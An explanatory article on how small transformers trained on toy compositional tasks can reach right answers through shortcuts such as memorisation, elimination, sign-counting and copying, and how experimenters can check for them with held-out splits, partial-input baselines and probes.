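# Shortcuts in small transformers trained on toy compositional tasks, and how to test for them

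## What a toy compositional task is, and how a right answer can come from the wrong rule

A toy compositional task is a small artificial problem whose answers come from combining simpler facts. Researchers train neural networks on such problems to learn whether a network can combine facts it has seen separately. A person does this when they work out from "Ann works for Bo" and "Bo lives in Oslo" that Ann's employer lives in Oslo. The networks are usually very small transformers, the design behind today's large language models. A network can often get the right answers from memory, or from a regularity in the data that the experimenter overlooked, so a high score alone doesn't show that it combines facts.

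### Small transformers, and why researchers train them

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and single symbols in a toy task. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and on a toy task the experimenter usually takes the most probable token as the model's answer.

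A transformer computes those probabilities from the input in stages, described in detail in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts, and adds information about the token's position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position a weighted sum of the lists at that position and the ones before it, with larger weights where the positions match better. A small network then reworks each position's list separately. After the last layer, an output step turns the final list into a score for every possible next token. The order of the layers matters for composition because a layer can only use what earlier layers have produced. A model that must answer a two-step question immediately therefore has to finish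 the first step in an earlier layer than the second.

Training from scratch means starting with random values for the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and repeatedly nudging them to make the right token more probable. Some experimenters train the model to predict every token in the sequence, which is called next-token prediction, and others train it to predict only the answer.

According to Jurafsky and Martin, large language models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, used a much smaller model with 12 layers and embeddings of 120 numbers, which comes to about two million parameters. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used only three layers for most of their experiments.

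Small models are useful mainly because the experimenter can control what they learn from, though it also helps that training many of them takes little compute. When a large language model answers a two-step question, it is hard to tell whether it combined two facts or had already seen the answer in its training text. Ramesh and colleagues built a synthetic task for this reason, and Pruthi and colleagues raised the same problem three years later. A model trained from scratch on a toy task has seen only items the experimenter wrote, so pretraining cannot contaminate the test. The experimenter also knows exactly what computation the model is supposed to learn, called the intended rule, and can alter the task to see what changes.

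### A running example

Suppose an experimenter makes up 20 items, written A to T, and 10 operations, written f1 to f10. Each operation is a random permutation of the items, which means it sends every item to some item and never sends two items to the same one. The experimenter draws the ten permutations once and keeps them fixed.

An atomic fact is a single-step item of the form "x f", with answer f(x). There are 20 × 10 = 200 of them. A composed query chains two steps in the form "x f g", with answer g(f(x)), so the operations apply from left to right. The two operations may be the same, which gives 20 × 10 × 10 = 2,000 composed queries.

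Say the draw has f3 sending C to M, and f7 sending M to H.

| Input | Answer | Kind of item |
|---|---|---|
| C f3 | M | atomic fact |
| M f7 | H | atomic fact |
| C f3 f7 | H | composed query |

The intended rule for answering "C f3 f7" is to look up what f3 does to C, which gives M, and then look up what f7 does to M. The intermediate result M is called the bridge value. The composed query has no position for M in the input or the answer, so a model that follows the rule has to compute M internally.

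Guessing without using the input is right 1 time in 20, so the chance level is 5%. Always giving the same answer also scores 5%, because the operations are permutations and each item is therefore the answer to exactly 100 of the 2,000 composed queries.

### A real task of this kind

Ramesh and colleagues used a larger, related task. Their inputs are strings of six symbols from an alphabet of ten, and their main functions are lookup tables that replace each symbol with another, one to one. Tokens at the start of the sequence specify which functions to apply. There are five slots, each with a choice of four functions or a do-nothing option, which gives 3,125 compositions.

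The results depended heavily on the output format. When the model wrote out every intermediate string before the final one, training on somewhere between 30 and 100 compositions was enough for it to handle nearly all 3,125. When it gave the final string directly, it failed to generalise even after training on 2,000 of them. It also failed with only two lookup tables in a row, after training on 500 of the 625 possible combinations. The direct format did work when one function swapped symbols and the other reordered the string.

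Their direct-format scores on the five-function task were low but not zero. Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar test with random lookup tables, scored only compositions absent from training, and got exactly zero. They think the earlier scores were probably above zero because the averages included trained compositions, and because do-nothing functions can make a "new" composition identical in effect to a trained one.

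The running example uses the direct format, with two random lookups on the same item. So it would be surprising if a small transformer scored well on pairs of operations it had never trained on, and the experimenter should look for a mundane explanation first.

### Two functions that fit the same data

Suppose the experimenter picks one composed query at random from each of the 100 ordered pairs of operations, holds out those 100 for testing, and trains the model on the other 1,900 and all 200 atomic facts.

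The function g(f(x)) fits the training data perfectly, and so does a list of the 1,900 answers with a random guess for anything not on the list. The test distinguishes the two because the list answers only about 5% of the new queries correctly.

A slightly more sophisticated function also passes the test. It treats each pair, such as "f3 f7", as a single operation with its own table, and stores the 19 answers supplied in training. For the missing starting item, it answers with the one item of the 20 that is not among those answers. This must be correct because one permutation followed by another is still a permutation, so every item occurs exactly once as an answer for each pair. The function scores 100% on both the training and test queries without computing a bridge value.

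No score on these data could distinguish elimination from the intended rule. Their results differ when all 20 queries for a pair are missing from training. The intended rule still gives H for "C f3 f7", while elimination has 20 candidates left, so its accuracy drops to 5%. Training may well never lead a transformer to use elimination, but the score gives no grounds for ruling it out.

The 100 test queries in the first split are in-distribution because the experimenter drew them in the same way as the training items. Queries from a pair kept out of training are out-of-distribution because the experimenter deliberately drew them in a different way. Trained networks can be far more accurate on the first kind of query than on the second. Pruthi and colleagues report that their models reached 100% on the training data and 90–100% on new input strings run through familiar compositions. On unfamiliar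 compositions of random lookup tables, the direct-format models got nothing right. Testing only on new strings would have missed this failure. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports a smaller but still large gap on a task that chains operations on binary numbers. Accuracy on the chains used in training was 88–94% whichever pair of operations the experimenters held out, while accuracy on the held-out pair ranged from 28% to 73% across four cases.

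Two models can also get perfect training scores but learn different things. In *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026) trained BERT, a standard transformer, and ALBERT, a variant that reuses the same weights in every layer, on chains of length four. Both reached 100%. At lengths five and six, BERT fell to around 50%, which is chance when there are two possible answers, and only ALBERT could handle the longer chains.

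Models with the same design and training data can still learn different rules. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained small transformers on pairs of additions and subtractions. Two of the operations were "subtract 2" and "subtract 8", which together subtract 10 in either order. They deliberately trained the models to give the wrong answer, x − 6, for one order and left the other order out of training. A model that had learned each operation separately would answer x − 10 for the missing order, while a model that treated the two orders as interchangeable would answer x − 6. Models with small initial weights tended towards the first answer, and models with larger ones towards the second. Without the deliberate error, both rules would have given x − 10, so the answers would not have shown which rule a model had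 learned.

Even the random choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, can affect what a network learns. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, trained 50,000 recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. Their task was very close to the running example, with eight random permutations of eight strings and the 64 ways of chaining two of them. Most of the networks mastered the training items, but only about 2% got more than 80% of the withheld items right. The difference seemed to come from minor factors like the order in which the tasks appeared. Two strings were withheld from each composition, so a network using elimination could have got about half of the withheld items right, and the 2% were probably doing something better.

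### Shortcuts and confounds

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many failures of this sort under the name "shortcut learning". Researchers had already described them separately, under names such as "dataset bias", and psychologists had seen the same thing in animals. In one of the paper's examples, rats learned to find their way through a maze by smelling the paint on the walls. They had appeared to be distinguishing slight differences in the paint's colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

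As a demonstration, they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes were moved, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by location, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule the network uses.

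Geirhos and colleagues sort such rules into nested sets. Some rules fit the training data, some of those also work on new data of the same kind, and a few of those still work when the data change. They call a rule a "shortcut" only if it passes the ordinary test and fails the changed one. They count a memorised list, which fails even the ordinary test, as overfitting. For toy tasks, it helps to define a shortcut more broadly, as any computation other than the intended rule that gives the right answer on all or most of the training data. This definition includes both the memorised list and elimination, and an experimenter needs to rule out both.

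A confound is a feature of the data or set-up that lets a shortcut produce the result taken as evidence for the rule. With the rats, the confound was the smell of the paint and the shortcut was sniffing. In the running example, the confound is a split that leaves exactly one gap in each pair's table, and the shortcut is elimination. The experimenter can directly control only the confound, in this case by changing the split so that elimination no longer works.

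Geirhos and colleagues also adapt Morgan's Canon, a maxim from animal psychology, to machine learning. Their version is that we should not credit a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result well enough. They add that networks may well acquire such abilities, but that a good score on a dataset is not enough to show it.

### Terms for the checks

A surface form is one of the tokens or phrasings that can stand for a concept. The experimenter could give operation f3 a second token, u3, so that "C f3 f7" and "C u3 f7" are the same question, with the answer H. A link between the token f3 and certain answers might not carry over to u3.

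A random label is an answer drawn at random instead of worked out from the rule. A random-label control repeats the experiment with random labels and keeps everything else the same. For example, "C f3 f7" might be given the answer Q and keep it throughout training. A model can memorise that answer, but it cannot work it out from the atomic facts.

The partial-input baseline is the best score possible when part of the input that the rule needs is hidden. In the running example, if the starting item is hidden and only "f3 f7" is left, the best possible score over the full set of queries is 5%, because each of the 20 items is the answer once.

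The last two terms concern activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a quantity, such as the bridge value M, from the activations. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run to see whether the answer changes. Suppose the other run has bridge value D instead of M. If the patched activation carries that value, a model that follows the intended rule should change its answer from H to f7(D).

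## The shortcuts a toy task can contain

Experimenters can only rule out shortcuts they have thought of. Researchers found most of the shortcuts below by investigating why a model had scored suspiciously well or oddly badly. It is worth checking a new toy task for each of them before training a model.

### One token gives the answer away

In the running example, knowing an operation alone doesn't help predict the answer. Each of the 20 items is the answer to exactly 10 of the 200 composed queries that end in f7. An experimenter can easily lose this balance by making some facts common and others rare, as they are in ordinary text. Suppose that, for each operation, the program that generates the queries picks one fact, such as "M f7" with answer H, and uses it as the second step in half of the queries ending in that operation. For the other half, it picks evenly from all 20 facts for that operation.

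The intended rule stays the same, but a model can now ignore the starting item and the first operation and answer H whenever the last token is f7. This is right for the favourite half of the queries and for 1 in 20 of the rest, giving an accuracy of 52.5%, more than ten times the chance level. The model can also memorise the exceptions, so its training accuracy may still reach 100%. On test queries with an even spread of facts, the association alone is only 5% accurate. A longer ending such as "f3 f7" can also predict the answer, even when neither operation does so alone.

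*Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) describes a broader version of this in BERT. Researchers trained the model on SimpleLogic, a collection of logic problems in plain English in which the model judges whether a statement is true. Each subset of the collection has its own statistical patterns that go with the right answer. BERT failed to generalise from one subset to another, although switching subsets should have made little difference to a model that was working through the logic. The researchers concluded that reasoning problems contain countless such patterns, so removing a known one guarantees little.

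### Counting instead of chaining

*Unveiling Transformers with LEGO* (Zhang, Backurs et al., 2022) introduces a task in which the model follows a chain of assignments. Each input is a shuffled list of clauses. One clause sets a variable to +1, and each of the others sets a variable equal to another variable or to its negative. The model reports the value of every variable, which is always +1 or −1. The intended rule is to start with the variable set directly to +1 and work along the chain.

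One of their examples has six clauses: a = +1; b = −a; e = +b; d = −f; c = +d; f = +e. Following the chain gives the values below. (The paper prints wrong values for c, e and f.)

| Clause, in chain order | Value | Minus signs so far |
|---|---|---|
| a = +1 | a = 1 | 0 |
| b = −a | b = −1 | 1 |
| e = +b | e = −1 | 1 |
| f = +e | f = −1 | 1 |
| d = −f | d = 1 | 2 |
| c = +d | c = 1 | 2 |

A quicker way to find c is to count the minus signs in the list. There are two, which cancel, so the variable at the end of the chain must be 1. With an odd number of minus signs, it would be −1. The end of the chain is also easy to spot, because c is the only letter that occurs once. Counting all the minus signs doesn't give the value of e, since the model would first have to work out which ones come before e in the chain.

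Zhang and colleagues trained BERT and ALBERT from random starting weights on chains of 12 variables, numbered #0 to #11 in chain order. Both models learned #11 before almost all the other variables, although a model that works along the chain should learn it last. The researchers suggest that the models were counting minus signs. They inferred this from the order of learning and did not look for the count inside the models, though it is hard to see how else a model could get the end of a chain right without the middle. Later in training, accuracy on #11 dropped and then rose again along with accuracy on the other variables, apparently because the models had switched to a solution that worked for all of them. This change could not be detected from the final scores.

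To test whether the shortcut hurt generalisation, they trained models to report #0 to #4 and #11, then tested them on #5 to #10. They compared these with models trained on #0 to #4 alone, for which counting all the minus signs is useless. Although the models trained with #11 had strictly more information, they generalised worse, and the difference showed on #5 for BERT and on #6 for ALBERT. The counting shortcut is the obvious explanation, although the experiment doesn't rule out others.

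Two remedies seemed to work, again judging by the order of learning. One was to start from versions of BERT and ALBERT pretrained on ordinary text, which learned #11 no earlier than the other variables. The benefit didn't depend on knowing what "=" and "−" mean, because pretrained BERT did just as well when Zhang and colleagues replaced those symbols with arbitrary tokens. It seemed to come from pretrained BERT's attention patterns. Some link each token to its other occurrences, which helps to find where a variable comes up again, and others link neighbouring tokens, which helps to read a clause.

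The other remedy was to train parts of a fresh model's attention to imitate those patterns on random tokens. That model also avoided the shortcut, though it had never seen any text. The researchers speculate that pretrained BERT learns to chain before it has time to learn to count. Remedies may need to come early. In a later version of the task, Redman and colleagues found that further training on combined data did not remove BERT's shortcut, whereas ALBERT recovered.

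An experimenter can also change the task so that counting minus signs fails. In "a = +1; b = −a; b = −a", the repeated clause makes the number of minus signs even, but b is −1. A more thorough change is to use operations whose order matters. Zhang and colleagues also tried LEGO with the six ways of rotating and flipping a triangle, where counting no longer gives the answer. Order also matters for the random permutations in the running example, where "f3 f7" and "f7 f3" usually lead to different items. If every operation had instead moved the item some number of places along the alphabet, a model could have added up the moves in any order.

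### Premises that always come in the same order

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 transformer from scratch on calculations of one to five steps. In a typical problem, m = 16 − 5, z = m − 11 and b = z + 22, and the model has to give the value of b immediately. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 22.

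When the lines always came in the order of calculation, the model got every test problem of up to five steps right. It also got 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones, although it had never trained on problems that long. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the lines and trained a new model, accuracy was still 100% on two-step problems but only about 40% on five-step ones.

The second model's errors depended on how many variables came after a minus sign. On five-step problems with no such variables, it was right at least 90% of the time. With one, accuracy fell to between 9% and 20%, and with two it was 3% or 4%, about the same as guessing among 23 possible answers. Lin and colleagues concluded that the model was adding up the numbers, each with the sign in front of it. For the problem above, this gives 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22, which is correct. If the middle line is z = 11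 − m instead, the answer is still 22, but the model's method gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 after wrapping round. The order of the lines in the test problems made little difference to this model's accuracy, as expected if it just adds up signed numbers.

It is harder to classify what the fixed-order model had learned. Each line used the result of the line before, so the model never had to match variable names, and Lin and colleagues count this as a shortcut too. But the model did calculate step by step. They used activation patching to swap in activations from a problem with different numbers in the first two lines. The effect on the answer faded from the third line onwards if the second line still had the same result, and was stronger if the result differed. Accuracy collapsed when they stopped the model from attending to anything before the current line, and recovered quickly once it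 could attend to the previous line as well. This is good evidence that a small transformer can chain calculations internally. It doesn't show whether the model can find the right premise when the lines are shuffled, and an experimenter who wants to claim that has to vary the order in both training and testing.

### Guessing among the possible answers

In the running example, the model has to learn the atomic facts during training. Other tasks put new facts in each input. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave a three-layer transformer five unrelated chains per input. Each chain had two links, from a source to a bridge and from the bridge to an end, and the links of different chains could be interleaved. The input finished with one of the sources, and the model had to name the end of that chain, with the other four chains as distractions.

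For roughly the first 400 training steps, the model learned only to pick one of the five chain ends at random. This strategy is right 20% of the time, while guessing among all 30 tokens in the vocabulary would be right about 3% of the time. An experimenter who used 3% as the baseline might well report that the model was beginning to do two-step reasoning. If the input contained only one chain, the same strategy would score 100%.

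Guo and colleagues worked out how the model did this from its attention patterns and the "logit lens", a method that applies the model's output step to an intermediate activation to see which tokens that activation makes most likely. A bridge occurs twice in the input, once as the target of a link and once as the start of another. The model added up evidence for every token that was the target of a link and subtracted evidence for every token that started one, so the bridges cancelled out and the ends remained. This calculation does not depend on which source the query names.

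Around step 800, the model changed abruptly and was soon almost perfect. It now followed the intended rule. Its second layer looked up the bridge belonging to the query's source, and its third layer used that bridge to look up the end.

The researchers saw signs of the same guessing in Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters that Meta released in 2023. A single distracting chain roughly halved the probability it gave to the right answer. After brief training on 1,000 prompts with one distraction each, it also handled prompts with four. We would expect this from a model that had learned the intended rule, since a lookup works however many other chains there are. Varying the number of chains is therefore an easy test, because a guessing model's accuracy falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on as chains are added.

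### Copying from an answer that training reveals

Models that generate answers of several tokens are usually trained with teacher forcing, which means they learn to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens, even if they would have generated different ones. This can make most of an answer trivial to predict.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed this with "path-star" graphs, which have a central node and several arms of equal length. The input lists all the links in random order and names the centre and the node at the tip of one arm. The model has to write out the path from the centre to that tip. The only real decision is which arm to enter, and the easy way to choose is to trace the path back from the tip, since only one link leads into each node.

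During training, though, the model can predict every node after the first without looking ahead. It is given the previous node of the correct path, so it can find the one link that leads outwards from that node and copy the node at the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer. Once a model has learned the cheat, only the first node still requires it to look ahead, and they argue that this is too little to learn from.

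Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different kind of sequence model, until the models fitted up to 200,000 graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose an arm at random, so with d arms they got about 1 path in d right. According to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), this happened even with two arms and paths of five nodes. To confirm that the models were copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first node and let them continue. In nearly all settings, the models followed that node's arm to its tip almost every time, even when it was the wrong tip.

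The model's score here depends heavily on the scoring method. Take five arms with four nodes each beyond the centre. If the experimenter shows the model the correct earlier nodes during the test, it gets the last three nodes right by copying and the first one right a fifth of the time, for an average of 80%. If it has to write the whole path unaided, it scores 20%. The running example avoids this problem because its answer is a single token. But if the model had to write the bridge value before the answer, as in "M H" for "C f3 f7", its accuracy on H with M in view would only show that it knows the atomic fact "M f7".

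Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two ways of removing the difficulty. When they asked for the path in reverse, starting from the tip, even models trained from scratch could solve the task. When they replaced the correct earlier nodes with placeholder tokens, most models could no longer fit the training data, but on some of the easier graphs the models learned the task properly. Bachmann and Nagarajan took this as evidence that the cheat had caused the failure.

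Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes that the cheat is the only cause of the failure. He made the task learnable, at least on small graphs, with ordinary next-token training and the cheat still available. For example, he named a random node on the arm as the goal, instead of always the tip, or mixed graphs of different sizes. He argues that these changes help because they supply easier versions of the same problem, from which a model can build up the full search. None of his methods scaled well to larger graphs, and he leaves open why the easier versions are necessary. His results weaken the claim that next-token training cannot teach a model to look ahead. But his methods do not prevent the copying, so the experimenter still has to score answers that the model writes unaided.

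He also found shortcuts that his own design choices had created. For example, if the links of each arm stay together and in order, the model can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the tip.

### Sub-steps learned in an unexpected order

*Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) trained a six-layer transformer with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers between 0 and 999. The model learned the thousands digit of the sum first and the units digit last, whereas people add from the units upwards because each column may carry into the next. Making the model write the units digit first slowed learning and did not change this order. In multiplication by a single digit, models learned the digits from both ends towards the middle.

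They propose that training picks up the strongest available correlation first and weaker ones later, starting with single tokens that predict the answer. If one of the four numbers begins with 9, the sum is likely to be large, so that digit helps predict the thousands digit. No single input digit carries any information about the lower digits of the sum. The units digit of the sum, for instance, is equally likely to be any digit regardless of the first number's units digit, because adding the other three numbers randomizes it. An input digit helps predict the sum's digit in the same column only in combination with the carry out of that column, which a model has to represent first.

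To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The lower digits were still correct, and a model could have learned them by ordinary column addition. After hundreds of thousands of training steps, its error rate on most of them was still close to chance. Because the random digits might have disrupted training, the researchers also ran a version with correct answers in which the thousands digit did not count towards training. The error rate on the lower digits still stayed at about 90%.

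In sorting, an unusual order of learning seems to leave the trained model with weaknesses. The model learned to compare the different digits of the numbers in parallel, and it sometimes output a number that was not in the input, made from the front of one input number and the end of another. These mistakes were more common when different digits implied different orders, as with 6589 and 6682, where the second digits put the first number lower but the last digits put it higher. The rate of these mistakes was 6.63% when the digits conflicted and 3.61% when they agreed, while the model's overall error rate on ordinary test data was 1.7%.

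The reversed order in addition also appeared with other seeds, in models up to ten times larger, and in a pretrained model with a billion parameters. All of this evidence comes from inputs and outputs, so how the models calculate internally is still unknown. A partly correct sum may look like addition with a few errors when the model has learned only to estimate the sum's rough size, so it is worth scoring each sub-step separately throughout training.

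### When a shortcut is exact

Some alternatives to the intended rule give the right answer on every possible input, so it seems odd to call them faults. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied such solutions for automata, which are systems that move between a fixed set of states as they read input symbols. The running example is an automaton whose state is the current item and whose input symbols are the operations. The obvious way to follow a chain of T operations is to apply them one at a time, which takes a transformer about T layers. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than T.

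"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that a shortcut always exists for a finite automaton. Suppose the running example had chains of eight operations. A model could combine neighbouring operations into four tables, combine those into two and then into one, and look up the starting item in the result. That takes three rounds instead of eight, and doubling the length of the chain adds only one more. For the large class of automata that break down into simple counters and memory cells, the paper also proves that a fixed number of layers is enough for chains of any length. For the remaining automata, a fixed number of layers cannot be enough unless a widely held conjecture about computational complexity is false.

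Trained transformers find such solutions. Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, with 100 symbols per input. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on new inputs of the same kind. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, because the models saw at most a million inputs, a tiny fraction of those possible.

However, the shortcuts that models learned in training were less reliable than the ones in the proofs. One automaton tracks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. A transformer can do this in a single layer by counting the ones and checking whether the total is odd. But in a random string of 100 digits the total nearly always falls between 35 and 65, so a model trained on such strings has almost no chance to learn which totals outside that range are odd. The models were less accurate when the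 proportion of ones was further from half, and when strings were longer than those in training. The problem disappeared when the researchers trained a transformer to write down the state after each symbol and to attend mainly to recent positions.

The more important question about an alternative solution is whether the trained model gets the right answer on every input that the experimenter's claim covers. If the claim is about strings of any kind, a model that fails on unusual totals has a fault, even if a complete version of its method would be elegant. Counting minus signs in LEGO has the same problem. It gives the right answer for the last variable of a single unbroken chain, but a claim about following chains also covers the variables in the middle. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* describes a similar failure with an operation that sends several inputs to the same output.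 The model learned an approximation that worked well enough on the training chains but not on the held-out pair.

A model that passes on all those inputs may still not take the steps the experimenter expects. In the running example, it could combine the atomic facts for f3 and f7 into a single table and then look up C. This table would work even for pairs the model had never trained on, unlike the pair tables of the previous section, which came from answers supplied in training. The experimenter could fairly say that the model combines separately learned facts. But because it uses a different algorithm, it would be wrong to say that the model first works out that f3 sends C to M and then applies f7 to M. No set of right answers can show which method the model uses, so the experimenter would have to look inside it.

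It would help to know in advance which kind of solution training will favour. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) lists this as an open question for transformers on a closely related task.

### A checklist

| Shortcut | Symptom | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| One token or a short ending predicts the answer | The score stays well above chance when the rest of the query is hidden | Compute the partial-input baseline; test on queries with an even spread of facts |
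| Counting instead of chaining | The model learns the end of the chain before the middle | Score every position during training; add repeated clauses or use operations whose order matters |
| Relying on a fixed order of premises | Near-perfect scores, but only ever on one order | Shuffle the premises in training and in testing |
| Stringing numbers together with their signs | Accuracy falls as more variables follow a minus sign | Group the test problems by the number of subtracted variables |
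| Guessing among the ends of chains | Accuracy is close to one divided by the number of chains | Vary the number of distracting chains |
| Copying from the revealed part of the answer | High accuracy per token, but few complete answers are right | Make the model write the whole answer unaided; give it a wrong first token and see whether it carries on |
| Piecing the answer together from separate correlations | Some digits are right long before others; outputs mix parts of different inputs | Score each digit separately; test on items where the digits give conflicting signals |
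| An exact algorithm, incompletely learned | Errors appear only at unusual counts or lengths | Vary the counts and lengths well beyond the training range |
| An exact algorithm, fully learned | No errors at all | Look for the bridge value inside the model, if the claim depends on it |

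## Working out what each shortcut would score before training

After listing the possible shortcuts, the experimenter can work out how well each would score on the planned test. This usually takes only a short program, and it is much less work than finding a flaw in the test after training. Comparing the model's accuracy with chance is often not enough, because a guesser that reads only part of the input can easily score above chance.

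### Hiding part of the input

The usual check, training a model on only part of the input, comes from research on ordinary language. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that classifiers trained only on hypotheses do better than chance, so the hypotheses must contain clues to an answer that should depend on both sentences. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) got 70% this way on SNLI, a dataset with three possible answers. A model that read both sentences got 88%.

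The procedure has four steps: choosing which part of the input to keep, cutting every training and test item down to that part, training a new model from scratch on the shortened training items, and testing it on the shortened test items. Training a new model is important because one trained on full inputs might do badly simply from never having seen an incomplete input.

On a toy task, the experimenter can often skip the training and calculate the best possible score. They group together all the items that look the same once part of the input is hidden, and find the most common answer in each group. The baseline is the share of items for which that answer is right:

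baseline = Σ_v max_a P(v, a)

Here v is what remains visible, a is an answer, and P(v, a) is the share of items with that visible part and that answer. These are the scores for the 2,000 composed queries in the running example:

| Hidden | Left of "C f3 f7" | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting item | f3 f7 | 5% |
| Starting item and first operation | f7 | 5% |
| Both operations | C | roughly 10% |
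| First operation | C f7 | about 22% |
| Last operation | C f3 | about 22% |

In the last row, the bridge value is M, and the ten operations are equally likely to come next. Each sends M to one of the 20 items at random. The probability that all ten results are different is (20 × 19 × … × 11) / 20¹⁰, or about 6.5%. In the other 93% of cases, at least two operations send M to the same item, and a guesser that names that item is right at least 2 times in 10. The guesser's average accuracy is therefore at least 0.93 × 20% + 0.07 × 10%, or about 19%. Counting the cases where three or more operations agree raises it to about 22%. The exact figure depends on the permutations drawn, so the experimenter should compute it for their own draw.

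A score of 19% on this task therefore doesn't show whether a model can use both operations, even though it is almost four times the chance level. Hiding the first operation gives the same baseline as hiding the last, because the final operation never sends two items to the same place and so leaves any coincidences from the first step unchanged.

A trained baseline could have missed this. Suppose a guesser memorises which answers follow "C f3" in the training queries, and the test query is "C f3 f7". It has seen the answers for the other nine operations, but they don't help it predict the tenth because the experimenter drew each permutation independently. It would score about 5%. A model that has also learned the atomic facts can do better by looking up that f3 sends C to M and then naming the item that M most often goes to. This works 22% of the time even on new queries. Calculating the best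 possible score is therefore safer than relying on what one particular guesser learns.

The experimenter can lower this baseline by choosing operations so that no two send the same item to the same place. With ten such operations the baseline is exactly 10%, and with 20 it is 5%. But the 20 operations then send M to 20 different items, so a model trained on 19 of those answers can find the last one by elimination.

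### Counting tokens and copying neighbours

A guesser that counts how often each token occurs and ignores the order is also worth trying. In the running example, its input would include C, f3 and f7 but not which operation comes first. That usually leaves two possible answers, so its best score is a little over 50% when the operations differ. When the same operation occurs twice, its best score is 100%, which brings the average to about 57%. A model with that score may not have learned that order matters.

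Longer inputs allow even cruder guessing rules. The experimenter can pick a simple count, such as the number of minus signs, and tabulate the most common answer for each count. On the unbroken LEGO chains of the previous section, this table would always give the correct value of the last variable.

Another simple guesser copies the answer from the training item most similar to the test item. This can expose test items that nearly duplicate training items, such as "new" compositions that differ from a trained one only in where the identity function appears.

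In the running example, 37 composed queries differ from "C f3 f7" in a single token. Nineteen have a different starting item, and their answers are all wrong for "C f3 f7", because applying the same two permutations never sends two different items to the same place. The other 18 have a different first or second operation, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of having the right answer. Copying the answer to one of the 37 at random is therefore right only about 2.4% of the time, half the chance level. A score reliably below chance is also a warning, because it means that the neighbours' answers carry information about the missing one, and elimination uses that information.

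### What high and low baselines mean

A high baseline shows that a cue exists, but as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of AI judges, points out, it doesn't show that a model trained on the full input uses the cue. A model could follow the intended rule perfectly even on a task full of cues. To find out whether a model uses a cue, the experimenter usually needs test items on which the cue points to the wrong answer.

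Subtracting the baseline from the model's score can also mislead. *Auditing Failure Attribution* notes that the difference equals the share of items only the model gets right minus the share only the guesser gets right. Suppose a model scores 60% on the earlier version of the running example, in which always naming the favourite answer scored 52.5%. The model might get everything the guesser gets, plus another 7.5% of the queries. Or it might get 30% that the guesser misses and miss 22.5% that the guesser gets. In the first case, the model may just have memorised a few exceptions, while in the second it is clearly doing something different from the guesser. The experimenter can tell the two cases apart by comparing the model's answers with the guesser's item by item.

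A low baseline is even easier to misread. Feng and colleagues altered SNLI by putting one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The nine possible pairs of code words gave away the answer as follows:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | implies | neither | contradicts |
| C in premise | contradicts | implies | neither |
| E in premise | neither | contradicts | implies |

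Each code word appears equally often with all three answers, so seeing only one code word doesn't help a model predict the answer. But a model that sees both code words can score 100% by memorising nine pairs, without reading the rest of either sentence. Elimination in the running example similarly needs all three tokens, so no baseline that hides one of them will reveal it.

The same thing happens in real data. When Feng and colleagues gave their hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the extra word was "camera" and the hypothesis was about a boy crying. The most similar training examples had children smiling at cameras, so "camera" and "crying" together suggested a contradiction, a shortcut that a person wouldn't normally think to test for.

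### A model that seemed to follow 80 steps

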